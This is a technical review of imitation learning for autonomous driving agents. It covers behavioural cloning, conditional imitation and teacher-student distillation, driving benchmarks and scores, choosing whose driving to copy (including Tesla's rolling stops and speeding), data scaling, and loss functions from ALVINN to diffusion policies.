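# Aligning driving agents by imitation: behavioural cloning, conditional imitation learning and teacher-student distillation

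## What aligning a driving agent by imitation means

Imitation learning methods train a program to do a task by having it copy recordings of an expert. In self-driving research, the program is a driving agent, which takes in camera images and other sensor readings and steers, accelerates and brakes a car. *End-to-end Autonomous Driving* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2023) traces the approach to 1988, when a small neural network named ALVINN turned input from a camera and a laser range finder into steering. Developers still start with imitation. *Post-Training in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a two-stage routine in which the agent first learns from expert driving and developers then refine it with other signals, such as corrections from a stronger driver or scores for its own manoeuvres.

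Aligning an agent means getting it to behave as people want, and copying people looks like a direct way to do that. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) makes this argument: "An agent imitating aligned human behavior sufficiently well should be aligned as well." This requires the behaviour to be good to begin with and the copy to be close enough, even in situations that no recording contains. Even a perfect imitator performs only as well as its source.

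### One moment at a junction

Suppose a car is approaching a junction where the passenger's route turns right. The light is green, and a cyclist is riding along the kerb just ahead. The agent's observation is everything it receives at that instant: the camera images, the car's speed and usually a navigation hint. The policy is the learned function that turns this observation into an action.

The action can be a set of control signals, such as a steering angle and a braking force, or a planned path, which is a list of points where the car should be over the next few seconds. In *WOD-E2E* (2025), by Xu, Lin and colleagues at the self-driving company Waymo, a path has twenty points, four per second for five seconds. A separate controller must then convert the points into steering and pedal movements. Control signals avoid that step, but they can make the driving jerky, and they tie the network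 to the handling of one vehicle. Chen and colleagues found no clear difference in performance between the two.

A human driver slows down, lets a cyclist clear the corner, and then turns. She is the expert, the person whose driving the agent copies. In other projects, the expert is a program. A recording of what the expert observed and did is a demonstration, and a training set is a large collection of demonstrations.

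A rollout is a stretch of driving that the policy produces itself. If the policy takes a turn slightly too wide, the next camera image shows the kerb from an angle that the expert's recordings may not include. This is distribution shift, a difference between the situations in the training data and those the policy encounters on the road. If the policy drives worse because the view is unfamiliar and drifts even wider, the result is a compounding error.

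A reward is a number that rates behaviour, such as plus one for clearing a junction and minus ten for touching a cyclist. Reinforcement learning trains a policy by trial and error to collect as much reward as possible. Plain imitation needs no reward, so the developer doesn't have to design one. It also avoids trial and error, which is dangerous near cyclists. Chen and colleagues point out that reinforcement learning requires a setting in which unsafe actions are tolerable, so almost all driving research that uses it has stayed in simulation.

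### Three ways of copying

Behavioural cloning is ordinary supervised learning. For each recorded observation the policy makes a prediction, a loss function measures how far the prediction lies from what the expert did, and training adjusts the policy to make the average loss small. Given N pairs of an observation o and an expert target y, training looks for the parameters θ that minimise

(1/N) · Σ L(y, π_θ(o)),

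where π_θ is the policy and L the loss. Nothing in the formula refers to what happens after the action.

At a junction, some recorded drivers turned right and others went straight on when they saw much the same view, so a behavioural cloning agent cannot tell from the image alone which way its passenger wants to go. Conditional imitation learning therefore adds a command or goal to the observation. In Waymo's dataset, the command is left, straight or right. Other systems supply a target point, which is a coordinate on the planned route.

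In teacher-student distillation, the student learns to match another policy, the teacher. The teacher is often privileged, meaning it has information the student never gets. *DriveAdapter* (2023) describes the usual arrangement, in which the teacher learns to drive from the true states of surrounding road users and map elements, while the student clones the teacher's behaviour using only raw sensor data. *LEAD* (2025) refers to this two-stage method by its common name, Learning by Cheating.

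Unlike a set of recordings, a teacher can provide an action for any situation, including those the student reaches through its own mistakes. It can also provide more than its final choice. In *TerraTransfer* (2026), the student matches both the teacher's probabilities over actions and its internal features, so that scenes the teacher's network represents as similar are also similar in the student's. The teacher learned to drive without expert demonstrations, so a system trained by distillation need not imitate a human driver, even indirectly.

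### "Do this" and "this was better"

A demonstration fully specifies what to do in a given situation, so a policy can be trained on it without having tried anything itself. But it carries no information about the alternatives. If the loss measures only distance, it penalises paths half a metre to the left and right of the expert's equally, even if the one on the right clips a cyclist. Yang and colleagues give a milder example, in which two paths are about equally far from the demonstration but one involves needless hard braking.

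The other kind of signal judges existing behaviour, either by comparing it with an alternative or by giving it a score. Yang and colleagues write the comparison as a pair of behaviours for the same observation, one preferred and one rejected. Preference optimisation trains the policy directly on such pairs. A reward model is a learned function that scores behaviour, usually fitted to human choices or demonstrations, and the policy is then trained to achieve a high score.

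Verdicts are often easier to collect than demonstrations. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* notes that people can often judge a task they could not perform, whereas demonstrations have to come from someone competent. But verdicts also give less information. A preferred path may still be a poor one, and the policy learns little from a comparison of two nearly identical paths.

Whether the data are human recordings does not determine which of the two signals a system learns from. Aurora's *AI Alignment*, a self-driving company's account of its own methods, describes a function that assigns a reward to a path in a given scene, fitted so that the driving humans actually did comes out as most probable. The decision-making part of the system therefore receives a ranking, even though that ranking is derived from demonstrations.

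### Two meanings of "top-down"

"Top-down" here means that a learner copies the wanted behaviour from an expert who already has it. This differs from learning in which the learner finds the behaviour for itself, using scores on its own attempts. The label is a convenience and covers all three methods above.

Machine ethics uses the word in nearly the opposite sense. Gabriel and Ghazavi (2021), in *The Challenge of Value Alignment*, take the distinction between top-down and bottom-up approaches from Wendell Wallach and Colin Allen. A top-down approach starts from an explicit moral theory or set of principles and builds algorithms that implement it. Isaac Asimov's three laws of robotics are the standard example. A bottom-up approach lets the agent learn from human behaviour or feedback without a full theory. Zeng, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-level Value Alignment in Agentic AI Systems*,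 use the same division for agents built on language models. By that standard, cloning a human driver is bottom-up.

The ethicists' distinction remains useful for driving because their worry about bottom-up methods applies directly. Gabriel and Ghazavi observe that even when an agent behaves well, it is hard to know precisely what it has learned from its examples. The driving literature calls one version of this problem causal confusion, in which a policy relies on a signal that accompanies the expert's action but isn't the reason for it. For example, a policy might brake at the junction because the car is already slowing, not because of the cyclist.

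### Tests and scores

In an open-loop test, the policy makes predictions about recorded scenes and an evaluator compares them with the recording. The predictions don't affect where the recorded car goes. Such tests are quick and use real traffic and sensor data. In a closed-loop test, the policy drives, and each action determines what it observes next. Drift can therefore show up only in a closed-loop test.

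Because closed-loop testing on real roads is expensive and risky, most researchers use a simulator. CARLA, an open-source simulator used throughout this literature, renders a town with its traffic and weather, produces the camera images a car would receive there, and computes how the car moves. Later sections refer to five scores.

| Score | Kind of test | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Driving score | Closed loop, in CARLA | Percentage of the route completed, times a penalty factor for infractions; 100 is the maximum |
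| Success rate | Closed loop, in CARLA | Percentage of routes that the car finishes with no infraction other than driving too slowly |
| Average displacement error | Open loop | Mean distance between the predicted path and the recorded one; lower is better |
| NAVSIM score | Short simulation of a recorded scene in which other road users do not react | Safety, progress and comfort of one four-second plan, from 0 to 1 (often multiplied by 100) |
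| Rater feedback score | Open loop | Agreement with paths that human experts have graded from 0 to 10 |

The driving score has two versions. Under CARLA's *Evaluation Criteria for the Leaderboard 2.1*, the penalty factor is 1 / (1 + Σ c·n), where n is the number of infractions of one type and c is the coefficient for that type: 1.0 for hitting a pedestrian, 0.7 for hitting a vehicle, 0.4 for running a red light. A car that completes its route but runs one red light scores 100/1.4, or about 71. The older version multiplies together a separate factor for every infraction, 0.7 for running a red light and 0.6 for hitting a vehicle. *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) gives it as the formula for Bench2Drive, a widely used set of 220 short CARLA routes. A car that completes its route with one of each infraction scores 42 under the old formula and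 about 48 under the new one. CARLA's organisers changed the formula because the old one could reward an agent for stopping partway.

Success rate is the stricter measure, since running one red light turns a completed route into a failure. Bench2Drive has five routes for each of 44 scenario types. *Bench2Drive-Plan* (2026) states the exception for minimum-speed infractions shown in the table.

NAVSIM sits between the two kinds of test. As *NAVSIM* (2024) explains, the policy receives real sensor data once and commits to a four-second plan. A simulated car follows the plan while the other road users move as they did in the recording. The score is

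collision × road × (5 · progress + 5 · time margin + 2 · comfort) / 12,

with every term between 0 and 1. An at-fault collision with another road user, or leaving the drivable area, sets the whole product to zero; hitting a static object halves it. A clean, comfortable plan that makes 80% of the possible progress scores about 0.92. For scale, the human drivers' own paths score 95% on the benchmark's filtered scenes, and a car that simply holds its speed and heading scores 22%.

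The second version of the benchmark adds terms for traffic lights, driving direction and lane keeping, and waives a penalty if the human driver broke the same rule. It also tests the policy on synthetic follow-up scenes. According to *Imagine Smarter, Drive Faster* (2026), these scenes count for more the closer they are to the point where the first plan ended.

Displacement error penalises any departure from the recorded path, even a reasonable one such as merging into a turning lane a little earlier or later than the recorded driver did. To address this, Waymo's rater feedback score uses expert judgements. Xu and colleagues had experts grade three different five-second paths for each critical moment, with at least one scoring above 6, so a policy can do well without matching what the recorded car did.

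### More than not crashing

A useful driving agent must do more than avoid collisions, which a car could do by never moving. CARLA's scoring also penalises an agent for running a red light or a stop sign, failing to yield to an emergency vehicle, and driving much more slowly than the traffic around it. CARLA ends the run if the car strays more than 30 metres from its assigned route, even if it does so safely. The agent receives route points and one of six commands (turn left, turn right, go straight, keep to the lane, or change lane to either side), and ignoring them counts as a failure because the passenger asked to go to a particular place.

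Predictability is harder to score. Other people on the road guess what a car will do next from how human drivers usually behave. A car that stops abruptly at a green light for no visible reason hasn't hit anything, but the driver behind may well hit it. Aurora describes its aim as driving that is both safe and human-like. The need for predictability is probably the best reason to use imitation in particular. Yang and colleagues note that fixed rules often miss whether a lane change is natural or a yield is well timed, and human demonstrations contain many examples of both.

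These aims can conflict. Leaving the road is normally a serious fault, but Xu and colleagues argue that a car might reasonably put its wheels partly off the road in an emergency. Somebody has to decide which aim takes priority, and on whose behalf. Gabriel and Ghazavi observe that technical alignment researchers have mostly assumed a system with a single human operator. How a car drives affects both the passenger who chose the route and a cyclist alongside who had no say in it, and an agent trained by imitation will weigh their interests roughly as its expert did.

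## Choosing whose driving to copy

An agent trained by imitation learns its expert's habits as well as the skill, so a developer has to decide early whose driving to record. None of the four main candidates is best in every respect.

| Expert | Cost | Realism | Rare events | Legality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary drivers in customers' cars | Cheap to record, expensive to sort | Real roads and real habits | Many, if the fleet is large | Includes everyday violations |
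| Selected or hired drivers | Wages and a car for every hour | Real roads, more uniform driving | Few per hour | An employer can insist on it |
| Rule-based program in a simulator | Engineers' time, then cheap computing | Artificial images and traffic | Any that a developer can script | Follows the rules its programmers wrote |
| Simulator driver trained by reinforcement learning | Heavy computing, plus designing the reward | Artificial, and may not drive like a person | Any that the simulator can generate | Follows the rules its reward enforces |

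Tesla is the best-known company that trains on its customers' driving. Its customers drive their cars anyway, but most of what the cars record is of little use. Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, has put the useful share at one mile in 10,000, according to Teslarati, a news site that covers the company. *Cars that learn from humans*, an extract from Walter Isaacson's 2023 biography of Musk, describes how Tesla sorted its recordings. By early 2023 its planning network had analysed 10 million frames of customers' video. Musk told the human labellers who graded the clips to look for things "a five-star Uber driver would do", and Tesla trained only on the clips that showed them.

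In *Scaling Laws of Motion Forecasting and Planning*, Baniodeh, Goel and colleagues (2025) used 447,000 hours of driving by Waymo's safety drivers, the staff who sit at the wheel of its test cars. The dataset excludes every mile that the software drove, even in part. An employer can tell its drivers to obey every sign and check that they do, but an ordinary hour of their driving is unlikely to contain more emergencies than an hour of anyone else's.

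In a simulator, a rule-based driver follows hand-written rules, such as keeping a set gap to the car ahead. If it drives badly, a programmer can look for the faulty rule. A driver trained by reinforcement learning may handle situations that no rule covers, but if its reward doesn't depend on using indicators, training gives it no incentive to signal. Both kinds are usually privileged, which causes other problems.

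Xu, Cui and colleagues (2026) warn in *A Survey on End-to-End Autonomous Driving Training* that simulated data needs careful calibration to keep behaviour realistic. Zheng, Yang and colleagues (2024) judged the gap between the CARLA simulator and real roads too wide, so they used real recordings in *Data Scaling Laws for Imitation Learning-Based End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, a study involving the Chinese carmaker Li Auto.

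### Rolling stops

The behavioural cloning loss doesn't distinguish an expert's skill from an expert's faults. If most recorded drivers roll through a stop sign, a policy that halts there has a higher loss than one that rolls.

Tesla's cars have rolled through stop signs for two reasons. The first was a feature that Tesla designed and released in October 2020. *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 22V-037* (2022), which Tesla filed with the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), lists the conditions. The owner had to have enabled the feature, and the car had to be approaching an all-way stop at less than 5.6 mph with good visibility. There could be no relevant moving cars, pedestrians or cyclists nearby, and no road into the junction could have a speed limit above 30 mph.

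Tesla met the regulator twice in January 2022, then decided to disable the feature by recalling 53,822 cars. Insurance Journal (2022) reported that Tesla knew of no collisions and that Musk maintained "there were no safety issues". But most US states require a full stop, according to The Drive, a motoring site.

Version 12 of Tesla's driving software, which Elon Musk demonstrated in August 2023, no longer had any code for stop signs and had learned from videos of human drivers. *Key Takeaways From Tesla CEO Elon Musk's FSD V12 Test Drive* (Kothari, 2023) describes the car slowing at a stop sign and crossing the painted line without halting. Ashok Elluswamy, who led the software team, said that only 0.5% of people in Tesla's data actually stop. Musk said that Tesla had specially trained the system to obey the sign because regulators insisted.

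Musk did not explain how, but with a figure of 0.5%, simple filtering would be wasteful because it would keep only about five of every 1,000 recorded approaches to a stop sign. A developer could repeat those five more often in training, but the drivers may have stopped for another reason, such as a car crossing in front of them. The policy might then learn to stop for traffic and ignore the sign. Alternatively, the developer could relabel the data by keeping the video but replacing the driver's path with one that halts at the line. The policy would then copy behaviour that nobody in the recording showed. Hired drivers told to stop every time would avoid both problems, but the developer would have to pay them.

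Any filter also depends on what the people applying it count as good driving. Passengers give five stars for a smooth, prompt ride and may not mind a rolling stop. InsideEVs' *Tesla Autopilot Trainers Were Told To Ignore ‘No Turn On Red’ Signs* relays a Business Insider investigation based on interviews with 17 current and former Tesla labellers. Some said Tesla had told them to disregard signs banning U-turns or right turns on red. One former worker understood that the aim was for the car to drive like a human, not like "a robot that's just following the rules". If these accounts are right, Tesla deliberately kept some violations in its training data.

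### Speeding

In February 2023, Tesla recalled 362,758 cars, partly because their software didn't always follow speed limits (Fortune, 2023). The company has since asked European regulators to let its system exceed the limit in some circumstances. *Article 39*, Tesla's safety dossier supporting that request, describes a network that learns to "imitate high quality and safe driving from humans". Tesla wants the car to be able to match the traffic around it, even when that traffic is moving faster than the detected limit.

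Tesla's evidence consists of 708 randomly chosen European samples in which the system was driving above the detected speed limit. In 98% of what Tesla calls high-speed cases, the car drove no faster than the median vehicle around it, so at least half of the surrounding vehicles were also speeding. The samples don't show how often the system speeds, because Tesla selected only moments when it was speeding.

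A driving agent can reasonably keep up with traffic, since a much slower car forces others to brake or overtake. But if the test is whether it matches the median speed, whatever most drivers do becomes acceptable. If cars judged this way were common, their own speeds would also help set the median, making the test partly circular.

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 sets a different benchmark. It calls for safety principles aimed at making self-driving vehicles at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers". A developer can't meet that standard just by showing that a habit is common. However, the Act's phrase doesn't specify what a careful driver does when everyone nearby is speeding. The standard also applies to authorised self-driving vehicles, whereas Tesla's system requires a supervising driver.

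Some violations probably have little to do with copying human habits. In October 2025 the US regulator, NHTSA, opened an investigation covering about 2.9 million Teslas (*ODI Resume*, 2025). By December the agency had 62 complaints and 14 reports filed under its standing order on crash reporting (*Information Request ID PE25012-01*, 2025). The allegations include running red lights, entering oncoming lanes and going straight from turn-only lanes. Few people drive into an oncoming lane out of habit, so some of these cases look more like errors of perception or of copying than habits learned from human drivers.

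### Cautious and risky examples

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Driving Style Alignment for LLM-powered Driver Agent*, tested how much the choice of human examples matters. They had 24 people drive a 5.7-kilometre urban route, then interviewed each one for up to two hours about why they made each manoeuvre. They used questionnaires and vehicle data to classify three drivers as risky and two as cautious. The risky drivers had average speeds of 7.4 to 7.7 metres per second, and the cautious drivers 5.1 to 5.3. The average for the whole group was 6.4.

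The researchers described selected decisions in short texts that gave the situation, the reasoning and the action. They put these texts in the prompt of GPT-4, a language model, which then chose driving actions in CARLA. A second copy of GPT-4 acted as a coach. It compared the first copy's recent decisions with the same human examples, and when it judged those decisions bad, it wrote a guideline for the first copy to follow. The researchers did not train the model on the examples, so this was alignment by prompting, not behavioural cloning.

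With both examples and coaching, the cautious driver had 0.00073 collisions per metre and the risky one had 0.00478, more than six times as many. Examples alone produced a smaller gap, 0.00146 against 0.00304, which suggests that the coach's feedback accounted for much of the difference. The risky versions also drove faster and braked less.

The direction of the effect is believable, but its size is very uncertain. Each version drove only about 1.5 kilometres, so the two main rates correspond to roughly one and seven collisions. Both rates are very high by human standards, partly because the researchers made the surrounding traffic prone to sudden lane changes and running red lights. GPT-4 also needed several seconds per decision, so the researchers had to slow the simulation down. Larger collections of driving styles have appeared since, such as StyleDrive, a 2025 dataset that Xu, Cui and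 colleagues list as having 30,000 scenarios from real recordings.

### More hours

Driving has a long tail, meaning many kinds of event that are each rare. An event that happens once in 10,000 hours would turn up about 45 times in Waymo's 447,000 hours, but could easily be missing from a dataset of 8,000 hours. Most recorded driving is routine. *Data Scaling Laws for End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Naumann, Gu and colleagues, 2025), a study from the chipmaker NVIDIA, used recordings that were 91.8% lane keeping, 5.2% turns and 3% lane changes.

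Naumann and colleagues trained policies on datasets that doubled in size from 16 hours of driving to 8,192. The error at the end of the predicted three-second path kept falling, but ever more slowly. From the fitted curve, they estimated that a further 1% improvement would take about 4,000 more hours and a 5% improvement about 273,000, or 33 times their largest dataset. These estimates may be too low, since an earlier fit predicted that 4,793 hours would be enough for a result that took 8,192. A larger image network matched the smaller one's best error with only about 3,000 hours.

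In closed-loop tests, the gains stopped much sooner. The distance the car drove in a simulator before leaving the drivable area levelled off at around one kilometre once the training set reached 256 hours. The test consisted of two highway scenarios with little traffic, and the policy had learned from real images but had to drive on rendered ones. Adjusting the training images to resemble the simulator's didn't remove the plateau, and neither did a larger planning network. In an older CARLA experiment, which a later section covers, training on 10 hours of data even worked better than training on 100.

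Waymo's results are more encouraging. Baniodeh and colleagues trained 84 models to predict the movements of eight road users at once, using processed positions, road lines and traffic lights instead of camera images. Prediction loss fell steadily as they increased computing power, model size and data together. The best model size grew in proportion to computing power raised to the exponent 0.63, and the best number of examples in proportion to it raised to 0.44. With ten times the computing power, the best model is about 4.3 times as large and trains on about 2.8 times as many examples. The best driving models were about 50 times smaller than language models trained with the same computing power, and needed correspondingly more data.

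After a short extra round of training to follow a route, the larger Waymo models also failed less often in 30-second closed-loop simulations. A failure meant causing a collision or making much more or much less progress than the human driver had made, so the score is partly another measure of imitation. Because data and model size grew together, the study didn't isolate the effect of extra hours of driving data. It does show that closed-loop driving can keep improving with scale, which the NVIDIA experiment alone might have put in doubt.

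Waymo also trained some models without its own drivers, using only the other road users its sensors had tracked, and measured how well these models predicted the Waymo car's motion. Ten observed miles were as useful as two to three demonstrated miles. Observed driving could be a cheap supplement to demonstrations, although Waymo's own test cars recorded all of it, and other companies' sensors might give different results. Using it also means copying ordinary drivers again, including their rolling stops.

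### More varied hours

Zheng and colleagues divided 30,000 hours of recordings into four million demonstrations. Average displacement error followed a power law with an exponent of −0.188 in the number of demonstrations, so each doubling of the data cut the error by about 12%. Closed-loop scores did not follow a power law. Safety and comfort improved quickly at first, but their improvement slowed somewhere between 200,000 and 700,000 demonstrations. Compliance with traffic rules rose overall but unsteadily, which the researchers attribute to the absence of traffic rules from the loss.

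They then held the total at two million and changed the mix. For one rare kind of lane change, they raised the number of examples from 4,972 to 21,836, still only about 1% of the dataset, and the error on that manoeuvre fell by a third. Under the overall power law, the same improvement would have required about eight times as much data of every kind. For a rare type of merge onto a fast main road, increasing the number of examples from 643 to 1,485 cut the error by 17%. These are open-loop results, so they show closer copying of the rare manoeuvres, but not necessarily safer driving.

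A dataset doesn't need an example of every possible event. Zheng and colleagues also left all examples of steering around obstacles on a highway out of the training data. With enough other data, the policy handled these scenes about as well as familiar ones, apparently by combining fast driving with the obstacle avoidance it had learned at low speed.

A developer still has to decide which recordings to add. Dimlioglu, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling-Aware Data Selection for End-to-End Autonomous Driving Systems*, divide the available recordings into groups, for instance by city, and run small training trials on each. They then fit the expected gain from adding n clips of group i with the curve

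gain_i(n) = a_i · (1 − e^(−n/τ_i)),

where a_i is the most that the group can ever contribute and τ_i determines how soon its contribution levels off. The method repeatedly takes the next clip from whichever group currently promises the largest gain. In their experiment, Boston and Singapore helped most at first, Pittsburgh kept helping for longer, and Las Vegas contributed little and levelled off early.

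A driving model trained on 1,000 ten-second clips scored 72.0 on the second version of NAVSIM. Adding 4,000 randomly chosen clips, about 11 hours of driving, raised the score to 80.4, while adding 4,000 chosen by the new method raised it to 84.3. The new method needed about 82% fewer added clips than random selection to reach the same score. The benchmark checks only short plans, so the saving may not carry over to longer drives.

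Xu, Cui and colleagues suggest valuing a scene by a weighted sum of its risk, its rarity and the model's uncertainty about it. In the experiment by Dimlioglu and colleagues, selecting by uncertainty alone, by adding the 4,000 clips the model was least sure about, gave a score of 73.5, well below random selection. Choosing clips to be as different from one another as possible gave 83.6, so variety accounted for most of the new method's advantage.

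## Training a policy by behavioural cloning

To clone an expert, a developer matches each recorded observation to the expert's action, decides what form the policy's output will take, picks a loss, balances the data, trains a network and keeps the version that drives best. The training step is a minimisation over observation-action pairs:

θ* = argmin_θ Σᵢ wᵢ · L(π_θ(oᵢ), aᵢ).

As before, π_θ is the policy, a network with adjustable weights θ, and the loss L grows as the policy's prediction for the observation oᵢ moves away from the expert's action aᵢ. The new factor wᵢ sets how much recorded moment i counts. In the simplest version, wᵢ is 1/N for each of the N moments. "Argmin" means that θ* is the value of θ that minimises the weighted total.

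Every oᵢ comes from the expert's own driving, so the sum leaves out the situations in which a policy's small mistakes compound.

### ALVINN and DAVE-2

In the late 1980s, Pomerleau's *ALVINN* described a network with 1,217 inputs, 29 hidden units, 46 outputs and about 37,000 weights. Most of the inputs came from a camera image of 30 by 32 pixels. Forty-five of the outputs represented directions from sharp left to sharp right, and a converted Chevrolet van steered in the direction of the most active one. The first version learned without a human expert, from 1,200 computer-generated road pictures, each paired with the turn that would bring the van to the centre of the road seven metres ahead. On new artificial pictures, it came within two output units of the correct direction about 90% of the time. It also drove the van along a 400-metre path through a wood at half a metre per second.

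Pomerleau then switched to training on a human driver's steering. *Efficient Training of Artificial Neural Networks for Autonomous Navigation* explains that a driver who stays in the middle of the road never demonstrates how to get back to it. Software therefore made 14 shifted copies of each camera image, seven to the left and seven to the right in steps of 25 centimetres, and corrected the steering for each copy. A smaller network, with five hidden units, learned a road in about five minutes while a person drove at 4 mph. It could then drive at up to 20 mph, the van's top speed.

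Bojarski, Del Testa and colleagues (2016), in *End to End Learning for Self-Driving Cars*, applied the same idea at NVIDIA with far more data and computing power. Their system, DAVE-2, had about 250,000 weights and learned from about 72 hours of driving. Two extra cameras, one on each side of the central one, recorded real off-centre views, and software generated intermediate shifts and rotations. Each altered image came with a steering value that would bring the car back to the right position and heading within two seconds.

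On a typical drive from NVIDIA's New Jersey office, DAVE-2 steered about 98% of the time, not counting lane changes and turns onto other roads. It also steered for 10 miles on a busy highway without help. For its simulator, NVIDIA assumed that each human intervention lasts six seconds. On that assumption, 98% means one intervention about every five minutes.

### Matching images to actions

A camera and a car's controls usually run on separate clocks, so the first step is to synchronise their recordings. DAVE-2 stored time-stamped video with steering data from the CAN bus, the network that links a car's electronic parts. Bojarski, Chen and colleagues recall in *The NVIDIA PilotNet Experiments* (2020) that a phone time-stamped the steering data in the earliest prototypes, so they held its clock display in front of the cameras at the start of each recording. At 30 metres per second, an error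 of a tenth of a second pairs an image with the steering from a point three metres away. A network trained on such pairs would learn to turn too early or too late.

Wrong labels can also make a policy's predictions unstable. The path predicted by PilotNet, which grew out of DAVE-2, sometimes jittered from one frame to the next, and the team eventually traced this to mislabelled training examples. They began running a trained network over newly labelled recordings and, where its output differed greatly from the labels, sending the examples to their most experienced labellers.

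### Steering, waypoints or tokens

DAVE-2 output a single number, 1/r, where r is the turning radius in metres. The radius is infinite when the car drives straight, but 1/r is then zero, and it changes smoothly from negative for left turns to positive for right turns. DAVE-2 had no output for speed, so the car's adaptive cruise control controlled it.

The same steering angle can produce a different path on a banked road. Partly for this reason, Bojarski and colleagues changed PilotNet's output from a steering angle to a path, with training targets of 100 points one metre apart. A path also shows where the car is about to go, which makes it easier to combine with a separate obstacle detector.

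Recorded positions contain sensor noise, and a network trained on them also has to fit the noise. NVIDIA's *Alpamayo-R1* (2025) describes a driving model that predicts acceleration and curvature instead of positions, for 64 steps a tenth of a second apart. A simple model of vehicle motion then converts these values into positions. At 10 metres per second, a curvature of 0.02 per metre turns the car by about 1.1 degrees per step. Because the motion model computes each position from the one before, the path can't jump sideways.

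The third option is to divide each range of values into bins and give each bin a token, which a language model can predict like a word. In *Alpamayo-R1*, one path takes 128 values, and generating them one at a time is slow, so the model learns from tokens but uses a separate, faster decoder to drive.

The loss depends largely on the form of the output. Yang and colleagues note that developers usually train conventional planners with a regression loss, which measures distance from the expert's path, and train models built on large pretrained networks with cross-entropy, which measures how much probability the model assigned to the expert's tokens.

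### Two ways round an obstacle

Suppose an obstacle stands in the middle of the road with room on either side. Steering runs from −1, full left, to +1, full right. In 60% of the demonstrations the expert steers −0.3, and in the other 40% +0.3. Both are good driving, and both continue along the same route, so a navigation command wouldn't tell them apart. If the policy must give a single number x for this scene, its average squared error is

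0.6 · (x + 0.3)² + 0.4 · (x − 0.3)².

This loss is smallest at the mean of the demonstrations, 0.6 · (−0.3) + 0.4 · 0.3 = −0.06. The policy steers almost straight at the obstacle, which no expert did. Its loss is 0.086, whereas passing on the left, as most experts did, would give 0.144. Training would therefore push a policy back towards the obstacle even if it already passed safely.

Absolute error replaces the squares with plain distances:

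0.6 · |x + 0.3| + 0.4 · |x − 0.3|.

The minimum is now at the median, −0.3, so the policy passes on the left. But with an even split, every value from −0.3 to +0.3 has the same loss, including zero. And if most experts go left in one scene and right in a slightly different one, a network whose output changes gradually between the two will steer straight ahead in some scene between them.

A mixture output avoids having to settle on one number. The network gives several candidate actions, each with a probability and a spread:

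p(a | o) = Σₖ mₖ · N(a; μₖ, σₖ²).

Here N is a bell curve centred on μₖ with width σₖ, and mₖ is its share of the total probability. The loss is −log p(a | o), which is small when the network gives high probability to the expert's action. Two narrow curves at −0.3 and +0.3, with shares of 0.6 and 0.4, fit the demonstrations well. The car must pick one of them, because averaging the two would give −0.06 again.

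Tokens achieve the same thing without bell curves. For example, 21 tokens can represent −1.0, −0.9 and so on up to +1.0. Cross-entropy is lowest when the predicted probabilities match the frequencies in the data, which here means 0.6 for the token at −0.3 and 0.4 for the one at +0.3. The spacing between tokens limits precision, and plain cross-entropy penalises a near miss as heavily as a large error. ALVINN's 45 direction outputs were an early version of this scheme. Pomerleau reduced the second problem by training them towards a "hill" of target values, with 1.00 for the correct direction, then 0.89, 0.61, 0.32 and 0.10 for its neighbours on each side.

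ALVINN also had trouble at forks, where the network could favour two widely different directions and the van's steering often swung between them. This problem remains even when a policy can represent both choices. Predicting a path several seconds long should help, but the policy can still switch to the other direction at the next prediction.

Diffusion models learn to recover an expert's action from a noisy version of it. The noisy action at step t is

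aₜ = √ᾱₜ · a + √(1 − ᾱₜ) · ε,

where a is the expert's action, ε is random noise, and ᾱₜ falls from nearly 1 to nearly 0 as t increases. The network receives aₜ, t and the observation, and learns to predict ε. To drive, it starts from pure noise and removes a little at a time. Some starting points lead to about −0.3 and others to about +0.3. The loss is still a squared error, but a partly cleaned action already leans to one side, so in the later steps the network is no longer averaging over both. Flow matching is a close relative in which the network predicts the direction from the noise to the action.

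### Diffusion-2BC

Machado and Antonelo (2026), in *Diffusion-2BC*, combined the two kinds of loss:

α · (squared error) + (1 − α) · (diffusion loss).

One part of the network processes the image and feeds two outputs, a diffusion model and a direct prediction of the action. A weight α, between 0 and 1, sets how much the direct prediction counts during training. After training, the researchers discard the direct prediction and use only the diffusion model to drive. They compared this method with plain squared-error cloning and plain diffusion cloning.

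The first of the three datasets contained 20,000 small images of toy shapes, in which any point on any shape was a correct answer. The other two came from the CARLA driving simulator, where a simple feedback controller served as the expert and the policy received a top-down drawing of the road. One held about 1,900 observation-action pairs from a single route, with the planned route drawn on the image. The other held about 16,200 pairs from 34 routes and did not show the planned route, so the policy had to choose which way to go at each junction.

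| Test | Squared error | Diffusion | Diffusion-2BC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toy shapes: mean distance from a correct point (lower is better) | 4.02 | 0.68 | 0.61 |
| Route shown: share of the 3,000-step limit completed | 0.83 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Route shown: mean distance driven, in metres | 1,430 | 1,340 | 1,498 |
| No route, training town: best mean distance, in simulator units | 125 | 52 | 305 |
| No route, new town: best mean distance, in simulator units | 71 | 166 | 384 |

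Plain diffusion did worse than squared error in the training town when no route was shown, so a policy that can represent several choices isn't necessarily a good driver. The combined loss did best on every measure, but the figures without a route are less reliable than they look. For the training town, Machado and Antonelo reported the best of many saved versions, each tested on five runs from the same starting point. For the new town, they fixed five versions of each policy in advance, which is fairer, but still reported only the best one. These runs also continued through red lights and stop signs, and the study left moving traffic to future work. Diffusion was also slower, taking 32 seconds for 100 decisions on the researchers' hardware, compared with 5 for squared error.

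The squared-error policy also used a simpler network after the image-processing stage than the diffusion policies did, so the loss may not explain the whole gap between them. In *Much Ado About Noising*, Pan, Anantharaman and colleagues (2025) compared regression and flow-matching policies that used the same networks on 28 robot-control benchmarks, most of which involved handling objects. The two kinds of policy did about equally well on most tasks. Flow matching had a clear advantage on only a few, which demanded high precision.

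Pan and colleagues credit that advantage to computing the action in several supervised steps, with noise added during training. It did not come from representing several choices either. In situations that the researchers picked for their ambiguity, the sampled actions formed a single cluster. Averaging samples would be disastrous in the obstacle example, but averaging 64 of them here lowered success on the hardest of three tasks only from 80% to 76%.

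A network trained with squared error will average drivers' actions when they differ in situations that look alike to the network. It isn't clear how often this happens in real driving data, and neither study measured it in real traffic. A car's position in its lane may already reveal which way the driver is about to go, and a network can learn to use that.

### Balancing the data

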